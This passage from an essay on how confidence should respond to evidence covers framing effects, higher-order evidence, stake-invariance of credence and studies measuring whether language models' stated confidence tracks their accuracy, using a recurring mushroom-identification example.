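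If the defence is right that people use the wording to work out what is rare, the wording should stop mattering once they know. McKenzie and Mikkelsen tested this. When the hypotheses concerned familiar things and the researchers reminded participants which events were rare, the framing effect almost disappeared. Participants tended to choose the rare observation whether or not their hypothesis mentioned it. If they had simply preferred whatever the hypothesis mentioned, their choices would still have depended on the wording.

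### Evidence about the speaker or about the world?

A speaker's wording can reveal what they believe without showing that the belief is true. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math". This sentence asserts equality, but its grammar makes boys the standard. In two preregistered experiments, 1,593 people read a report that two groups had done equally well at maths, worded with one group or the other as the standard. They then had to choose which group was naturally more skilled.

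In the first experiment, 71% of participants said the statements of equality had influenced their answer. Among the rest, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard, and 35% chose boys when girls were. Among those who cited the statements, the figures were 51% and 29%. Holmes and colleagues also tested how well people could infer a fictional journalist's prejudices from similar sentences. Participants who chose the group used as the standard scored 80% on average, and those who chose the other group scored 70%. People who were better at recognizing the implication were therefore more likely to answer in line with it.

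Some people seem to have recognised the implication and rejected it. Those who cited the statements did no worse on the journalist test, but they were less likely to choose boys when the sentence matched the stereotype. This difference disappeared when the groups were children from Montana and Wyoming, where there was no obvious stereotype to resist. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence for discounting is indirect, because it relies on comparisons between experiments and on reasons people gave afterwards.

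They call it sensible to judge the groups differently based on the syntax. That seems right for a judgment about the speaker, but a judgment about ability needs a further step. If people would hold the stereotype whether or not it was true, wording that reveals the stereotype has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the claim about ability. Similarly, if the walker says "poisonous" because he distrusts all wild mushrooms, his wording is evidence of his distrust but not of whether this mushroom is poisonous.

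### When the choice of words carries no information

Speakers can also have a reason to conceal information. Leong (2020), in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, describes a game that 73 pairs of students played over 32 rounds. In each round, the speaker saw two cups of water and described one of them to the listener, either by how full it was or by how empty. The listener had to guess whether that cup was fuller or emptier than the other, hidden cup. In the first 16 rounds, both players earned a point for a correct guess, but in the last 16, the speaker earned a point only if the guess was wrong.

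| | Shared interests | Opposed interests |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker said "full" when the described cup was the fuller one | 76% | 58% |
| Speaker said "full" when it was the emptier one | 27% | 60% |
| Listener guessed "fuller" after "full" | 76% | 51% |
| Listener guessed "fuller" after "empty" | 33% | 50% |

The likelihood ratio of "full" fell from about 2.8 to just under 1, and listeners stopped relying on the word. They may have worked out the speakers' motives or learned from the feedback after each round that the wording no longer helped. Part of the original pattern may also have come from matching "full" with "fuller". When Leong asked 49 new pairs with shared interests about the hidden cup instead, they were as likely to settle on the opposite convention as on the usual one.

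People did much worse when they had to take someone's word that the wording was uninformative. In another of Leong's studies, 439 students rated the basketball player, and some read that a computer had chosen between "made" and "missed" at random. Those students showed about the same framing effect as students who believed that a fellow recruiter had chosen the wording. By Sher and McKenzie's standard, that response is irrational. Leong suspects that people can't combine what they know about the choice of words with an inference they make without noticing. The older theory that positive words evoke pleasant associations would predict the same result, and the game's results don't rule it out, because guessing which cup is fuller doesn't involve liking either cup.

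### What can a model know about the choice?

All of these experiments studied people. A language model learns from human writing, so it could plausibly pick up the same regularities, such as which questions worried people ask, but it usually knows much less about the particular speaker. The walker may have smelled something odd, but he may also be translating from another language or using an app whose developer wrote the question for him.

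A model that can't tell these situations apart should average over them. Suppose it thinks the "not edible" wording was equally likely to have been chosen by the walker, with the frequencies given earlier, or by a coin flip. The probability of that wording is then 35% if the mushroom is poisonous and 30% if it is edible. The odds that it is edible fall from 4 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1, so confidence falls to 77%, rather than the 67% that would be right if the walker had certainly chosen the wording. The model could also ask the walker whether anything about the mushroom worries him, since his answer would be far better evidence than a guess about his phrasing.

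Researchers often test models on a benchmark, a standard set of questions, built from a template, a fixed sentence with a gap for each claim. If they put every claim into both an "edible" and a "not edible" template, the wording has no connection with the truth, so the two versions are information equivalent. McKenzie and colleagues note that random assignment makes wordings uninformative in the same way in experiments on people. The model may not have been given this information. If its confidence drops to 67% on the "not edible" version, that is an error in the test, though the same habit could be useful when real walkers ask.

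That excuse applies only when the shift is in the right direction and about the right size, and it no longer applies once the researchers tell the model that a template chose the words. A model that understands this and still answers 67% is making the same error as the students who knew a computer had picked "made" or "missed".

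## Does confidence follow the evidence as it should?

If we know the likelihood ratio, as in the example of the sac at the base of the stem, we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the model's confidence should change when a walker adds a second photograph of the mushroom. But nobody knows the ratio for most of the questions that people ask a language model, so researchers need a standard they can measure.

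Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, base theirs on how often the model answers correctly. They give a model the same question with different pieces of evidence and call each combination an evidence state. If c is the model's confidence and p is its chance of answering correctly, then for any two evidence states s and t of one question,

c(t) − c(s) ≈ p(t) − p(s).

*When Should Context Change an AI Model's Stated Confidence?* uses the term "evidence sensitivity" to mean that a model's confidence changes by as much as new evidence changes its chance of being correct. If a second photograph raises a model's chance of naming the species correctly from 45% to 70%, its confidence should rise by 25 percentage points.

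The standard applies to confidence in an answer, which can change differently from credence in a claim. When the second photograph shows a sac, the credence that the mushroom is edible falls from 80% to 33%. The model's best answer switches from "edible" to "not edible", and its confidence in the new answer is 67%, 13 points lower than its confidence in the old one. If the sac had been stronger evidence and the credence had fallen to 5%, the model's confidence in its answer would have risen to 95%.

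Even a perfectly rational model couldn't meet the standard on every question, because p depends on the right answer, which the model doesn't know. Suppose the mushroom with the sac is edible. The model was right after the first photograph and is wrong after the second, so its chance of answering correctly has dropped from 1 to 0, while Bayes' rule lowers its confidence by only 13 points. Across many mushrooms, though, its average confidence matches its accuracy. Of 100 that match the first photograph, 80 are edible, so a model that always answers "edible" is right 80% of the time. With a second photograph of each, it would answer "not edible" for the 12 with a sac, 8 of them correctly, and "edible" for the other 88, 76 of them correctly. Its accuracy and average confidence both rise to 84%.

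### What calibration can miss

A model can be calibrated and still ignore the evidence. Li and colleagues show this by splitting a model's average squared error into two parts:

average of (c − p)² = average of (c̄ − p̄)² + average of (1/2m²) Σ δ(s,t)².

The averages on the right are over questions, with more weight on questions that have more evidence states. For each question, c̄ and p̄ are the average confidence and the average chance of success across its m evidence states, so the first part measures how badly the model misjudges each question's overall difficulty. In the second part, δ(s,t) is the change in confidence from s to t minus the change in the chance of success, and the sum covers every ordered pair of states. This part is zero only if confidence always changes by the same amount as the chance of success.

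The proof uses two facts about averages. The mean squared error equals the square of the mean error plus the variance of the errors, and that variance is half the mean squared difference between pairs of errors. The difference between the errors in two evidence states equals δ.

Suppose a model answers a medical question correctly 90% of the time with a blood test and 30% of the time without it. If its confidence is 60% in both states, its average confidence equals its average success rate, so the first part is zero. The blood test changes the success rate by 0.6 but doesn't change the confidence, so δ is 0.6 in one direction and −0.6 in the other, and the second part is (0.36 + 0.36)/8 = 0.09. The model would pass a calibration check, because it is right 60% of the time when it is 60% confident. But its confidence would not help a doctor decide whether to order the blood test.

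| Confidence without the test | Confidence with it | First part | Second part | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 70% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 40% | 100% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The model in the last row is always ten points too confident, but its confidence changes by the right amount in response to the blood test, so subtracting ten points would fix it. A correction like this would not help a model that gives the same number in both states.

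### How closely does confidence track success?

Li and colleagues tested four open models, Kimi K2.6 and three from the Qwen family, on three sets of questions. In the first set, the model had to choose among four abdominal diseases for real emergency admissions. In the second, it had to name the diagnosis in cases based on the US medical licensing exam. In both, the model always saw the patient's history, and the evidence states added different combinations of physical examination, imaging and other tests. The third set has three-step questions, each with three supporting Wikipedia paragraphs. Whenever the model saw any paragraphs, it saw exactly three, with unhelpful ones replacing any supporting ones left out, so it couldn't judge its chances by counting them. The researchers sampled ten answers in every evidence state to estimate the chance of success.

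They also asked each model to state the probability that it could answer correctly. For Kimi K2.6 and the largest and smallest Qwen models, the correlation between changes in this number and changes in success ranged from 0.10 to 0.41, where 1 means the two always changed in proportion. The correlations are weak partly because success was measured from only ten answers per state. A model that is right 90% of the time will often get eight or ten out of ten by chance. On the emergency cases, Kimi K2.6's measured success differed by at most 10 points in about three quarters of the comparisons, which is small enough to be chance. But noise can't fully explain the weak correlations, because they rose as high as 0.72 after training, with the same number of answers per state.

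One of the three-step questions asks whom the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia appointed as arbitrator. The model has to get from Islam to Ali and from Ali to Abu Musa Ashaari. Before any training, the researchers had the model choose between A (answer now) and S (seek more information) and used the probability of A as another measure of confidence. The paragraphs for the first two steps of questions like this one are relevant but not enough to find the answer. When the model had them, the probability of A was 0.71, although the model was right only 6% of the time.

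Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, found a similar weakness when clues arrived one at a time. In one game, models had to name a city from clues about features such as its continent and climate. Stated confidence was scored on a scale where 1 means it rose with every clue and 0 means it had no overall trend. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored −0.07 and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.17. A low score can also mean a model kept repeating the same number. Confidence should have risen in this game because Zhang and colleagues had selected helpful clues. Evidence that undermines a model's answer should lower its confidence.

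### Training on changing evidence

To improve on these results, Li and colleagues developed a training method called SuffiCE, short for Sufficiency Confidence Estimation. It calculates the model's confidence, c, by dividing the probability of the letter A by the combined probability of A and S. Training adjusts c towards p̂, the share of the ten sampled answers that were right, by minimising the penalty

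−p̂ log c − (1 − p̂) log(1 − c).

Like the Brier score, this penalty is strictly proper, so on average it is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of success, even though ten answers give only a rough estimate of that chance. The researchers train a copy of the model and keep using the original to answer the questions. The table shows how strongly changes in confidence correlated with changes in success.

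| Model | Measure | Emergency cases | Exam cases | Three-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Stated confidence | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| | SuffiCE | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Stated confidence | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| | SuffiCE | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Stated confidence | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| | SuffiCE | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

SuffiCE also lowered the Brier score by 20 to 60% compared with the untrained letter probabilities. When the model had only the first two paragraphs of a three-step question, its confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.16. Training on incomplete evidence accounts for part of the gain. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for the same number of steps on complete evidence alone reached a correlation of 0.53 on the three-step questions, compared with 0.67 when trained on all the evidence states.

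One exam case concerns a two-day-old boy with a bowel obstruction. The 9-billion-parameter model named the disease correctly in 20% of its answers from the history alone, in 40% with an X-ray added, and in 100% with a biopsy as well. Before training, its confidence at these three stages was 0.96, 0.99 and 1.00. After training, it was 0.50, 0.51 and 0.97, which was still too high at first but rose most when the biopsy was added, as accuracy did.

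A correlation doesn't show whether changes in confidence are the right size. On the three-step questions, changes in the model's internal probability still missed the changes in success by 24 to 29 points on average after training, compared with 34 to 40 points for stated confidence. The level of confidence also didn't carry over to new material. A model trained on the emergency cases, where most answers are right, was too confident on the exam cases, and one trained on the exam cases was too cautious on the emergency cases. Both models' confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones better than the untrained model's did. Because SuffiCE trains the internal probability, the number the model states when the walker asks might not improve at all, and an app would have to display the internal probability for him to benefit.

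### Missing and conflicting evidence

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) compared the effects of incomplete and conflicting evidence, using 45 invented patients whose symptoms suggested either Alzheimer-type decline or depression. Some descriptions were clear, some included signs of both conditions, and some left out information such as cognitive test results. The main model, OpenAI's small and now old gpt-4.1-nano, was given each description with three versions of the prompt, and it chose a diagnosis and stated its confidence.

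Nazzal estimated the effect of each problem after adjusting for the prompt and for how strongly the evidence favoured one diagnosis overall. Missing information lowered confidence by 4.8 points. Conflicting information lowered it by 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Nazzal concludes that the model didn't respond appropriately to competing evidence.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the adjusted figure alone. Under Bayes' rule, conflicting signs should lower confidence only by weakening the overall case for a diagnosis, and the adjustment has already taken the overall strength of the evidence into account. A remaining effect near zero is therefore roughly what we would expect from a model that weighs conflicting evidence well. It is more informative to compare accuracy and confidence directly. Averaging Nazzal's results for the cases that had a right answer gives these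 figures:

| Information | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 84% |
| Conflicting | 86% | 78% |
| Missing | 94% | 73% |

Compared with clear information, conflicting information lowered the model's accuracy by 14 points but its confidence by only 6, while missing information lowered accuracy by 6 points and confidence by 11. So the conclusion seems right after all, although it rests on very few errors. Five of the model's seven mistakes came from cases that mixed moderate evidence of Alzheimer-type decline with signs of depression. The model was right in 4 of 9 trials of these cases, with an average confidence of 73%, and the trials involved only three invented patients. The newest model Nazzal tried, gpt-5.5, diagnosed every such case correctly, so harder cases would be needed to find out whether conflicting evidence makes it overconfident.

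Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, found the same pattern in two 8-billion-parameter models that answered factual questions using a passage with the correct answer. When the researchers added two passages supporting a wrong answer, the models' average confidence stayed about the same but became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Liu and colleagues propose that a model given contradictory passages should disregard them and rely on what it already knows. That agrees with Bayes' rule if the passages are equally credible, because they cancel out. But if a mycology handbook supports "edible" and an anonymous forum post opposes it, a model that disregarded both would lose good evidence.

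### What irrelevant text does to a model

Text unrelated to a question has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change a credence. It can still affect how well a model answers. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays in front of 400 olympiad-level maths problems. All five models they tested became less accurate, by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the largest drop, from 73.8% to 64.0%, and it wrote half as much reasoning before answering.

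The plays didn't seem to confuse the models. When Rodionov and colleagues read the reasoning of one model, Qwen3-32B, on easier maths problems, they found only brief remarks by the model that the text was irrelevant. The model wrote about 12% less before its first possible answer and 36% less after it, so most of the missing reasoning was checking.

The researchers then tested whether the plays also affected confidence. They removed the last 64 tokens of Qwen3-32B's reasoning and had the model rate its confidence in the unfinished solution, changing only the text in front of the problem. For reasoning it had originally written without the plays, the model chose the top rating, "almost certain", 62% of the time with no extra text and 90% of the time after 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. The increase was smaller on a numerical scale, where the share of top scores rose from 86% to 90%.

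If confidence followed the evidence, it would have fallen instead, because Shakespeare gives a model no reason to trust its algebra more and tends to make its answers worse. Liu and colleagues also found that irrelevant passages raised average confidence. The extra text may make a model more confident and therefore less likely to check its work, but Rodionov and colleagues don't establish the mechanism. They also tested confidence with a different model and easier problems than in their main accuracy test, so their results don't show how overconfident the plays made any one model.

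### When should irrelevant text lower confidence?

*When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) reports that irrelevant text also lowered accuracy on one set of image questions, from 86.1% to 78.0%. If a walker pastes an unrelated article above a photograph of a mushroom, the mushroom is no less likely to be edible. But if the article lowers the model's accuracy on such photographs by eight points, the model should be about eight points less confident in its answer.

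Philosophers call information about the quality of one's own reasoning higher-order evidence. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) describes a medical resident who diagnoses a patient and then learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. His lack of sleep has no bearing on what is wrong with the patient, but it is a reason to be less confident in the diagnosis until he has rechecked it. Christensen points out that such evidence can matter for one person and not for another who has the same information. The resident's tiredness would give a well-rested colleague who reached the same diagnosis no reason to doubt it. Similarly, a second copy of the model that receives only the photograph has no reason to lower its confidence.

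Doubt about a model's reasoning also affects credence differently from evidence about the mushroom. Suppose half of the mushrooms that walkers photograph are edible, and the model correctly identifies 80% of the edible ones and 80% of the inedible ones. A mushroom it calls edible then has an 80% chance of being edible, and one it calls inedible has a 20% chance. If irrelevant text reduces the model's accuracy on both groups to 70%, these chances become 70% and 30%. Both move towards 50% because the model's answer is less informative. Evidence that the mushroom is inedible, such as a sac at the base of the stem, would instead lower both chances.

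Philosophers disagree about whether higher-order evidence should change beliefs about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* discusses a pilot, Aisha, who correctly works out from strong evidence that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then learns that at her altitude, where oxygen is low, pilots get such calculations right only half the time. Some philosophers think she should stay confident about the fuel, because her altitude has no bearing on how much she has. Others think it would be reckless to fly on. Under the Calibration Rule, which Roger White discusses, her confidence should equal her expected reliability, which is 50%.

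White's rule for stated confidence does better on the Brier score. If pilots in Aisha's position all say 99% and half of them are right, their average penalty is 0.49. If they all say 50%, it is 0.25. A defender of staying confident can reply that Aisha reasoned correctly, so 99% would have given her a better score. But neither she nor a passenger can tell whether she is one of the pilots who reasoned correctly. The walker is in the passenger's position, since he sees only the model's answer and its confidence.

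A model's confidence should drop by as much as the added text lowers its accuracy on that kind of question. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the Shakespeare plays left the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview at 89.6%, so its overall confidence should not have dropped. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. Liu and colleagues propose that irrelevant passages should change neither a model's answer nor its confidence, which is the right goal if a model can keep both unchanged. But if gpt-oss-120b kept its confidence at 78% while its accuracy fell to 58%, it would be 20 points overconfident.

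Removing the text, when possible, is better than lowering confidence. Rodionov and colleagues took the reasoning that Google's Gemma 4 31B had written after the plays and prompted the model to check everything again. Its accuracy on the olympiad problems rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the context and to 71.8% without them, close to its original 72.7%.

Distracting text can help identify unreliable answers. The method in *CaliDist* (2026) adds distractors to a question and adjusts the model's confidence according to how much its answers and confidence change. In tests on four models, accuracy was often above 80 or 90% for answers that rarely changed, and it dropped sharply as answers became less stable. An unrelated article is no evidence about the mushroom, but if adding it makes the model switch from "edible" to "poisonous", the walker has good reason to doubt both answers.

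## Should higher stakes make anyone more or less confident?

A mistake about the mushroom does far more harm when a child is about to eat it. According to the standard view in decision theory, the higher stakes should change how the model acts but leave its confidence at 80%.

### How stakes set the decision threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and silence earns nothing. A model with confidence p in its answer gains 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so on average answering is worth

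p − (1 − p)L.

This is zero or more when p is at least L/(1 + L), so L/(1 + L) is the decision threshold. The table applies the formula to a model that is 80% confident.

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Threshold | Expected value of answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 4 | 80% | 0 | Either |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 | Stay silent |
| 99 | 99% | −19.0 | Stay silent |

The threshold moves from row to row while the credence stays at 0.8.

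If staying silent also loses points, say s of them, the threshold falls to (L − s)/(1 + L). Suppose L is 9 and the walker is lost and starving, so silence loses 2 points. The threshold is then 70%, and a model that is 80% confident should answer, because its expected loss is 1 point instead of 2. Danger raises the threshold for answering and urgency lowers it, but neither should change the model's confidence, because neither is evidence about the mushroom.

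### The same odds for any stake

The philosopher Frank Ramsey made this separation part of what it means to have a degree of belief. *Stake-Invariant Belief* (Armendt, 2007) quotes a 1926 passage in which Ramsey says that anyone with a definite degree of belief in a claim is willing to bet on it "at the same odds for any stake". Someone with a credence of 0.8 would be willing to pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and $8,000 for a ticket that pays $10,000. The corresponding principle, stake-invariance, is that the stakes do not change how strongly one should believe a claim.

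Most people would turn down the $10,000 ticket, but they could do so without losing any confidence in the claim. Someone who has $10,000 and values any sum at its square root would value keeping the money at 100. Buying the ticket would leave them with $12,000 with probability 0.8 and $2,000 with probability 0.2, which is worth 96.6 on average, so they should refuse it even if they remain 80% confident. Ramsey avoided the problem by measuring stakes in value instead of money. Armendt likewise notes in *Pragmatic interests and imprecise belief* that if someone accepts different odds for large and small bets, a belief that varies with the stakes is only one possible explanation.

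Ramsey's condition is part of a model of belief, and Armendt leaves open whether we should always use that model. A more basic reason to accept stake-invariance is that a claim doesn't become more or less likely because more depends on it. Even Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, who think that the stakes affect whether a belief is justified, say the same in a passage Armendt quotes.

### When news of the stakes is evidence

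Learning what is at stake can still be informative. Armendt imagines John, who thinks there might be a storm but leaves home without bothering to take an umbrella. John then learns that his sister is spending the day at sea in a small sailboat, and he thinks about the storm quite differently. If he also changes his mind about how likely the storm is, he may have a good reason. The news should make him think a storm is less likely if his sister sails only when the forecast is good, and more likely if she enjoys dangerous weather.

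The child could be informative in the same way, though not merely by being nearby. Suppose the child's mother picked the mushroom and is serving it for dinner, and that she is three times as likely to serve a mushroom like this when it is edible as when it isn't. The odds that it is edible rise from 4:1 to 12:1, so the higher stakes come with a reason for the model to raise its confidence from 80% to 92%.

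Armendt (2018), in *Deliberation and Pragmatic Belief*, asks whether a belief can be stronger or weaker depending on the stakes when the believer has learned nothing new. He describes a professor whose student asks where in Ramsey's paper an example about yellow toadstools appears. The professor says it is in the last section. Soon afterwards, the professor gets the same question on a radio quiz, with an overseas trip as the prize, and starts to wonder whether the example came earlier. His belief may always have been weaker when a lot depended on it, or the prize may have made him search his memory again and find a reason for doubt.

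Armendt suspects that some beliefs vary with the stakes, but often in irrational ways. He considers a possible exception for beliefs about one's own choices. A man deciding whether to go to Damascus or Aleppo can reasonably become surer that he will go to Aleppo as it comes to look better, because where he goes, unlike whether a mushroom is poisonous, depends partly on his preferences.

### Can the stakes decide whether someone knows?

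The main philosophical challenge to the standard view began with pragmatic encroachment, the view that practical stakes affect whether someone knows something or is justified in believing it. Gao's *Credal Pragmatism* discusses an example from the philosophers Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder. Hannah tells Sarah that there are three sandwiches in the fridge, with almond butter on the right, tuna in the middle and peanut butter on the left. When a friend with no allergies asks for almond butter, Sarah offers her the sandwich on the right. But when Sarah's nephew, who has a severe peanut allergy, asks for a sandwich, she gives him the tuna, because she can't tell almond butter from peanut butter by looking.

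It seems natural to say that Sarah knows where the almond butter is when she serves her friend, but not when she serves her nephew. Yet Hannah's word is her only evidence both times. Philosophers disagree about what has changed. To compare their answers, suppose Sarah begins with a credence of 0.97 that the sandwich on the right is almond butter.

On a moving-threshold account, believing something means having a credence high enough to act on, and higher stakes require a higher credence. If the threshold is 0.9 for the friend and 0.999 for the nephew, Sarah's credence of 0.97 counts as belief only when she serves her friend. Brian Weatherson defended an account of this kind in 2005, arguing that someone's interests affect whether a reasonable degree of confidence amounts to belief, but not which degree is reasonable. In *Knowledge* (2024), he revised his account of belief, saying he should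 have focused on what goes into deliberation instead of what comes out of it. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, also let practical factors shift a kind of threshold for belief, though in a different way.

Ross and Schroeder object that a moving threshold makes beliefs too easy to lose. They imagine Stella, who is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam but wouldn't bet her life on it to win a penny. On a moving-threshold account, she would stop believing it as soon as someone offered her the bet. Ross and Schroeder instead treat belief as a disposition to take a claim as true when reasoning, which saves people from having to track every probability. Thinking about how bad a mistake would be can override this disposition without removing the belief. Sarah can therefore give her nephew the tuna while still believing that the sandwich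 on the right is almond butter.

Jackson's *Belief and Credence* describes dualism, the view that belief and credence are separate attitudes and neither reduces to the other. Elsewhere, she uses dualism to explain cases like Sarah's. On her account, someone facing high stakes can rationally keep a belief but should rely on her credence when deciding what to do. When deciding about the nephew's lunch, Sarah should consider the 3% chance that she has the wrong sandwich.

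Gao thinks that Sarah's credence itself falls. It would sound natural for Sarah to say that she is less confident than before, and odd for her to say that she is just as confident but no longer believes that the sandwich is almond butter.

| Account | What changes when the nephew arrives | Does it license a different number? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving threshold | How much credence belief requires | No |
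| Ross and Schroeder | Whether Sarah treats her belief as true in reasoning | No |
| Jackson | Whether Sarah should rely on her belief or her credence | No |
| Gao | Sarah's credence | Yes |

So someone can accept that the stakes affect knowledge without accepting that they should change a model's stated confidence. Jackson notes that one can consistently hold that the stakes affect rational belief and that evidence alone determines rational credence.

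The way people talk also supports Gao less than it first appears to. A referee pointed out that the oddness goes away if Sarah talks about how "likely" it is that the sandwich is almond butter, instead of how "confident" she is. Gao replies that "likely" usually refers to what the evidence supports. But when the walker asks how likely the mushroom is to be edible, he wants to know what the evidence supports.

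### Would limited reasoners do better with stake-sensitive credences?

*Credal Pragmatism* is mainly about how people's credences behave, but Gao (2022) argues in *Should credence be sensitive to practical factors?* that credences should respond to the stakes. Gao imagines a shopper who is buying lunch for a friend and notices no peanuts in a free sample of a salmon sandwich. The shopper's credence that the sandwich contains no peanuts might be 0.8 if the friend merely dislikes them, 0.7 if the friend has a serious allergy, and 0.9 if the friend has no allergy and the shopper is in a hurry. In general, danger moves credences towards 0.5 and urgency moves them towards 0 or 1.

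Gao accepts that an ideal reasoner wouldn't work this way, because such credences can lead to a guaranteed loss. Suppose a bettor has a credence of 0.8 in some claim and pays $4 for a ticket that pays $5 if the claim is true. Someone then offers her a $4,000 ticket that pays $5,000 if it is true. The larger stakes reduce her credence to 0.6, which raises her credence that the claim is false to 0.4. She therefore pays $2 for a ticket that pays $5 if the claim is false. She has now spent $6 on two tickets that will pay a total of $5 whether or not the claim is true.

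Gao defends letting the stakes affect confidence by arguing that people have limited time and mental capacity, so we should compare the benefits and drawbacks of habits they could realistically have. Their confidence responds to the stakes automatically. To prevent this, they would have to notice influences such as time pressure and background noise, then correct for them with calculations that even people trained in probability often get wrong. They are also unlikely to meet a trader who knows how their credences will change and can exploit it. Lower confidence protects them from rash decisions when mistakes are dangerous, and higher confidence helps them decide quickly when time is short. Gao concludes that these benefits outweigh a small loss of accuracy.

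Evidentialists, who hold that credence should be proportional to the evidence, can reply that a moving threshold provides the same protection. Suppose danger lowers an agent's credence from 80% to 70%. If the agent uses the right threshold, the drop changes its decision only when the threshold is between 70% and 80%, which means L is between about 2.3 and 4. But in that range the agent should have answered. When L is 3, for example, staying silent gives up an expected 0.2 points. When L is 9, the agent would have stayed silent with either credence.

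Lowering confidence does help someone whose threshold for acting is fixed. A person who acts on anything above 75%, whatever the stakes, would answer at 80% confidence and lose an average of 1 point when L is 9. If the higher stakes lowered this person's confidence to 70%, they would stay silent and lose nothing. Gao thinks that ordinary people are closer to this person than to an ideal reasoner, because applying decision theory to everyday choices takes too much effort. That may be true, but Gao argues for it without measuring the effort involved.

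The defence is less convincing for a model that advises other people. Calculating L/(1 + L) takes almost no computation, and the walker has his own decision threshold. If the model lowers its stated confidence because a child is present, and the walker requires higher confidence for the same reason, the danger affects the decision twice. The model could avoid this by giving the probability and warning about the poison separately.

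Pulling credences towards 0.5 when the stakes are high also has the strange effect of making a model more confident that a probably poisonous mushroom is edible. A model that was 30% confident might become 40% confident on learning that a child was about to eat it. Gao allows for correcting natural tendencies that produce biases, so a defender could make an exception here. But the exception would need a reason, and the obvious one is that the evidence about the mushroom hasn't changed.

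### Do high stakes justify checking again?

High stakes can justify checking again without the model first becoming less confident. This answers another defence of lower confidence, that doubt makes people look twice. Suppose a laboratory test would settle whether the mushroom is edible but deducts 0.5 points. The model would then be certain to answer correctly, so testing first is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. The model's credence before testing is 0.8, whatever the value of L. When L is 1, answering immediately is worth 0.6 points, so the model does better not to test. When L is 9, answering immediately is worth −1 and silence is worth 0, so testing is the best choice.

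Planning a test isn't a reason to lower confidence in advance either. The model should expect the test to raise its credence to 1 with probability 0.8 and lower it to 0 with probability 0.2, so its expected credence is still 0.8. The result is new evidence, so confidence should change once the model has it. Similarly, if the child's presence makes the model examine the photograph again and it notices a sac it had missed, the sac justifies lower confidence. If a careful second look finds nothing wrong, the model may have reason to be more confident.

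People's confidence can also rise after extra checking. Gao describes a 1987 experiment in which the psychologists Mayseless and Kruglanski briefly showed people digits. Participants could see each digit as many times as they liked and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each look. The researchers promised one group an attractive reward for identifying all 12 digits correctly. They told another group that forming clear-cut opinions was closely connected with high intelligence, and gave a third group no special instructions.

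| Group | Confidence at first | Number of looks | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for accuracy | 27 | 18.3 | 91 |
| No special instructions | 35 | 5.1 | 58 |
| Clear-cut opinions linked to intelligence | 51 | 3.2 | 78 |

People who needed a perfect score for the reward started with the lowest confidence, but they looked many more times and finished with an average of 91. Their final confidence could be rational, because they had seen much more evidence. The starting ratings support Gao better, since nobody had yet taken the extra looks. But people rated their confidence on a scale from no confidence at all to confidence beyond a shadow of doubt, not as a probability, so those who needed a perfect score may have set a stricter standard for calling themselves confident.

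### How the prospect of loss affects people's confidence

*Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning* (Lebreton, Bacily et al., 2019) tested whether people's confidence depends on what they could win or lose. In each of two experiments, 18 people repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols and learned by trial and error which one was better. Some pairs brought gains and others brought losses. With some pairs, participants saw only the result of their choice, and with others they also saw what the unchosen symbol would have brought. They rated their confidence after each choice, before seeing any result.

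Participants learned to avoid losses as well as they learned to seek gains, but they were less confident when avoiding losses. In the first experiment, their average confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 was 6.9 for gains and 4.7 for losses when they saw only their own result, and 6.6 for gains and 5.2 for losses when they saw both results.

In the second experiment, participants reported the probability that their choice was correct, from 50% to 100%, and had the best chance of a bonus if they reported it honestly. For some choices, a computer drew a random number between 50 and 100. If the number was higher than the participant's stated confidence, the participant played a lottery with that percentage chance of winning the bonus. Otherwise, the bonus depended on whether the choice was correct. A participant with an 80% chance of being correct does best by reporting 80%, because reporting 90%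 could mean missing a lottery with an 85% chance of winning, and reporting 70% could mean playing one with only a 75% chance. Even with this incentive, average confidence was 85% for gains and 77% for losses, although participants chose equally well in both cases.

This is good evidence that people's stated confidence changes with the stakes. It is weaker evidence that people become more cautious whenever more is at stake, because the possible gains and losses were the same size. Lebreton and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the prospect of gains raised confidence and that of losses lowered it, whether or not people had chosen correctly. That fits poorly with Gao's classification, which lists a large benefit from being accurate among the factors that lower confidence.

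Lebreton and colleagues trace the effect to a running estimate people seem to keep of how good the available options are on average. Participants were more confident when this estimate was higher, even though the better of two good symbols isn't necessarily easier to identify than the better of two bad ones.

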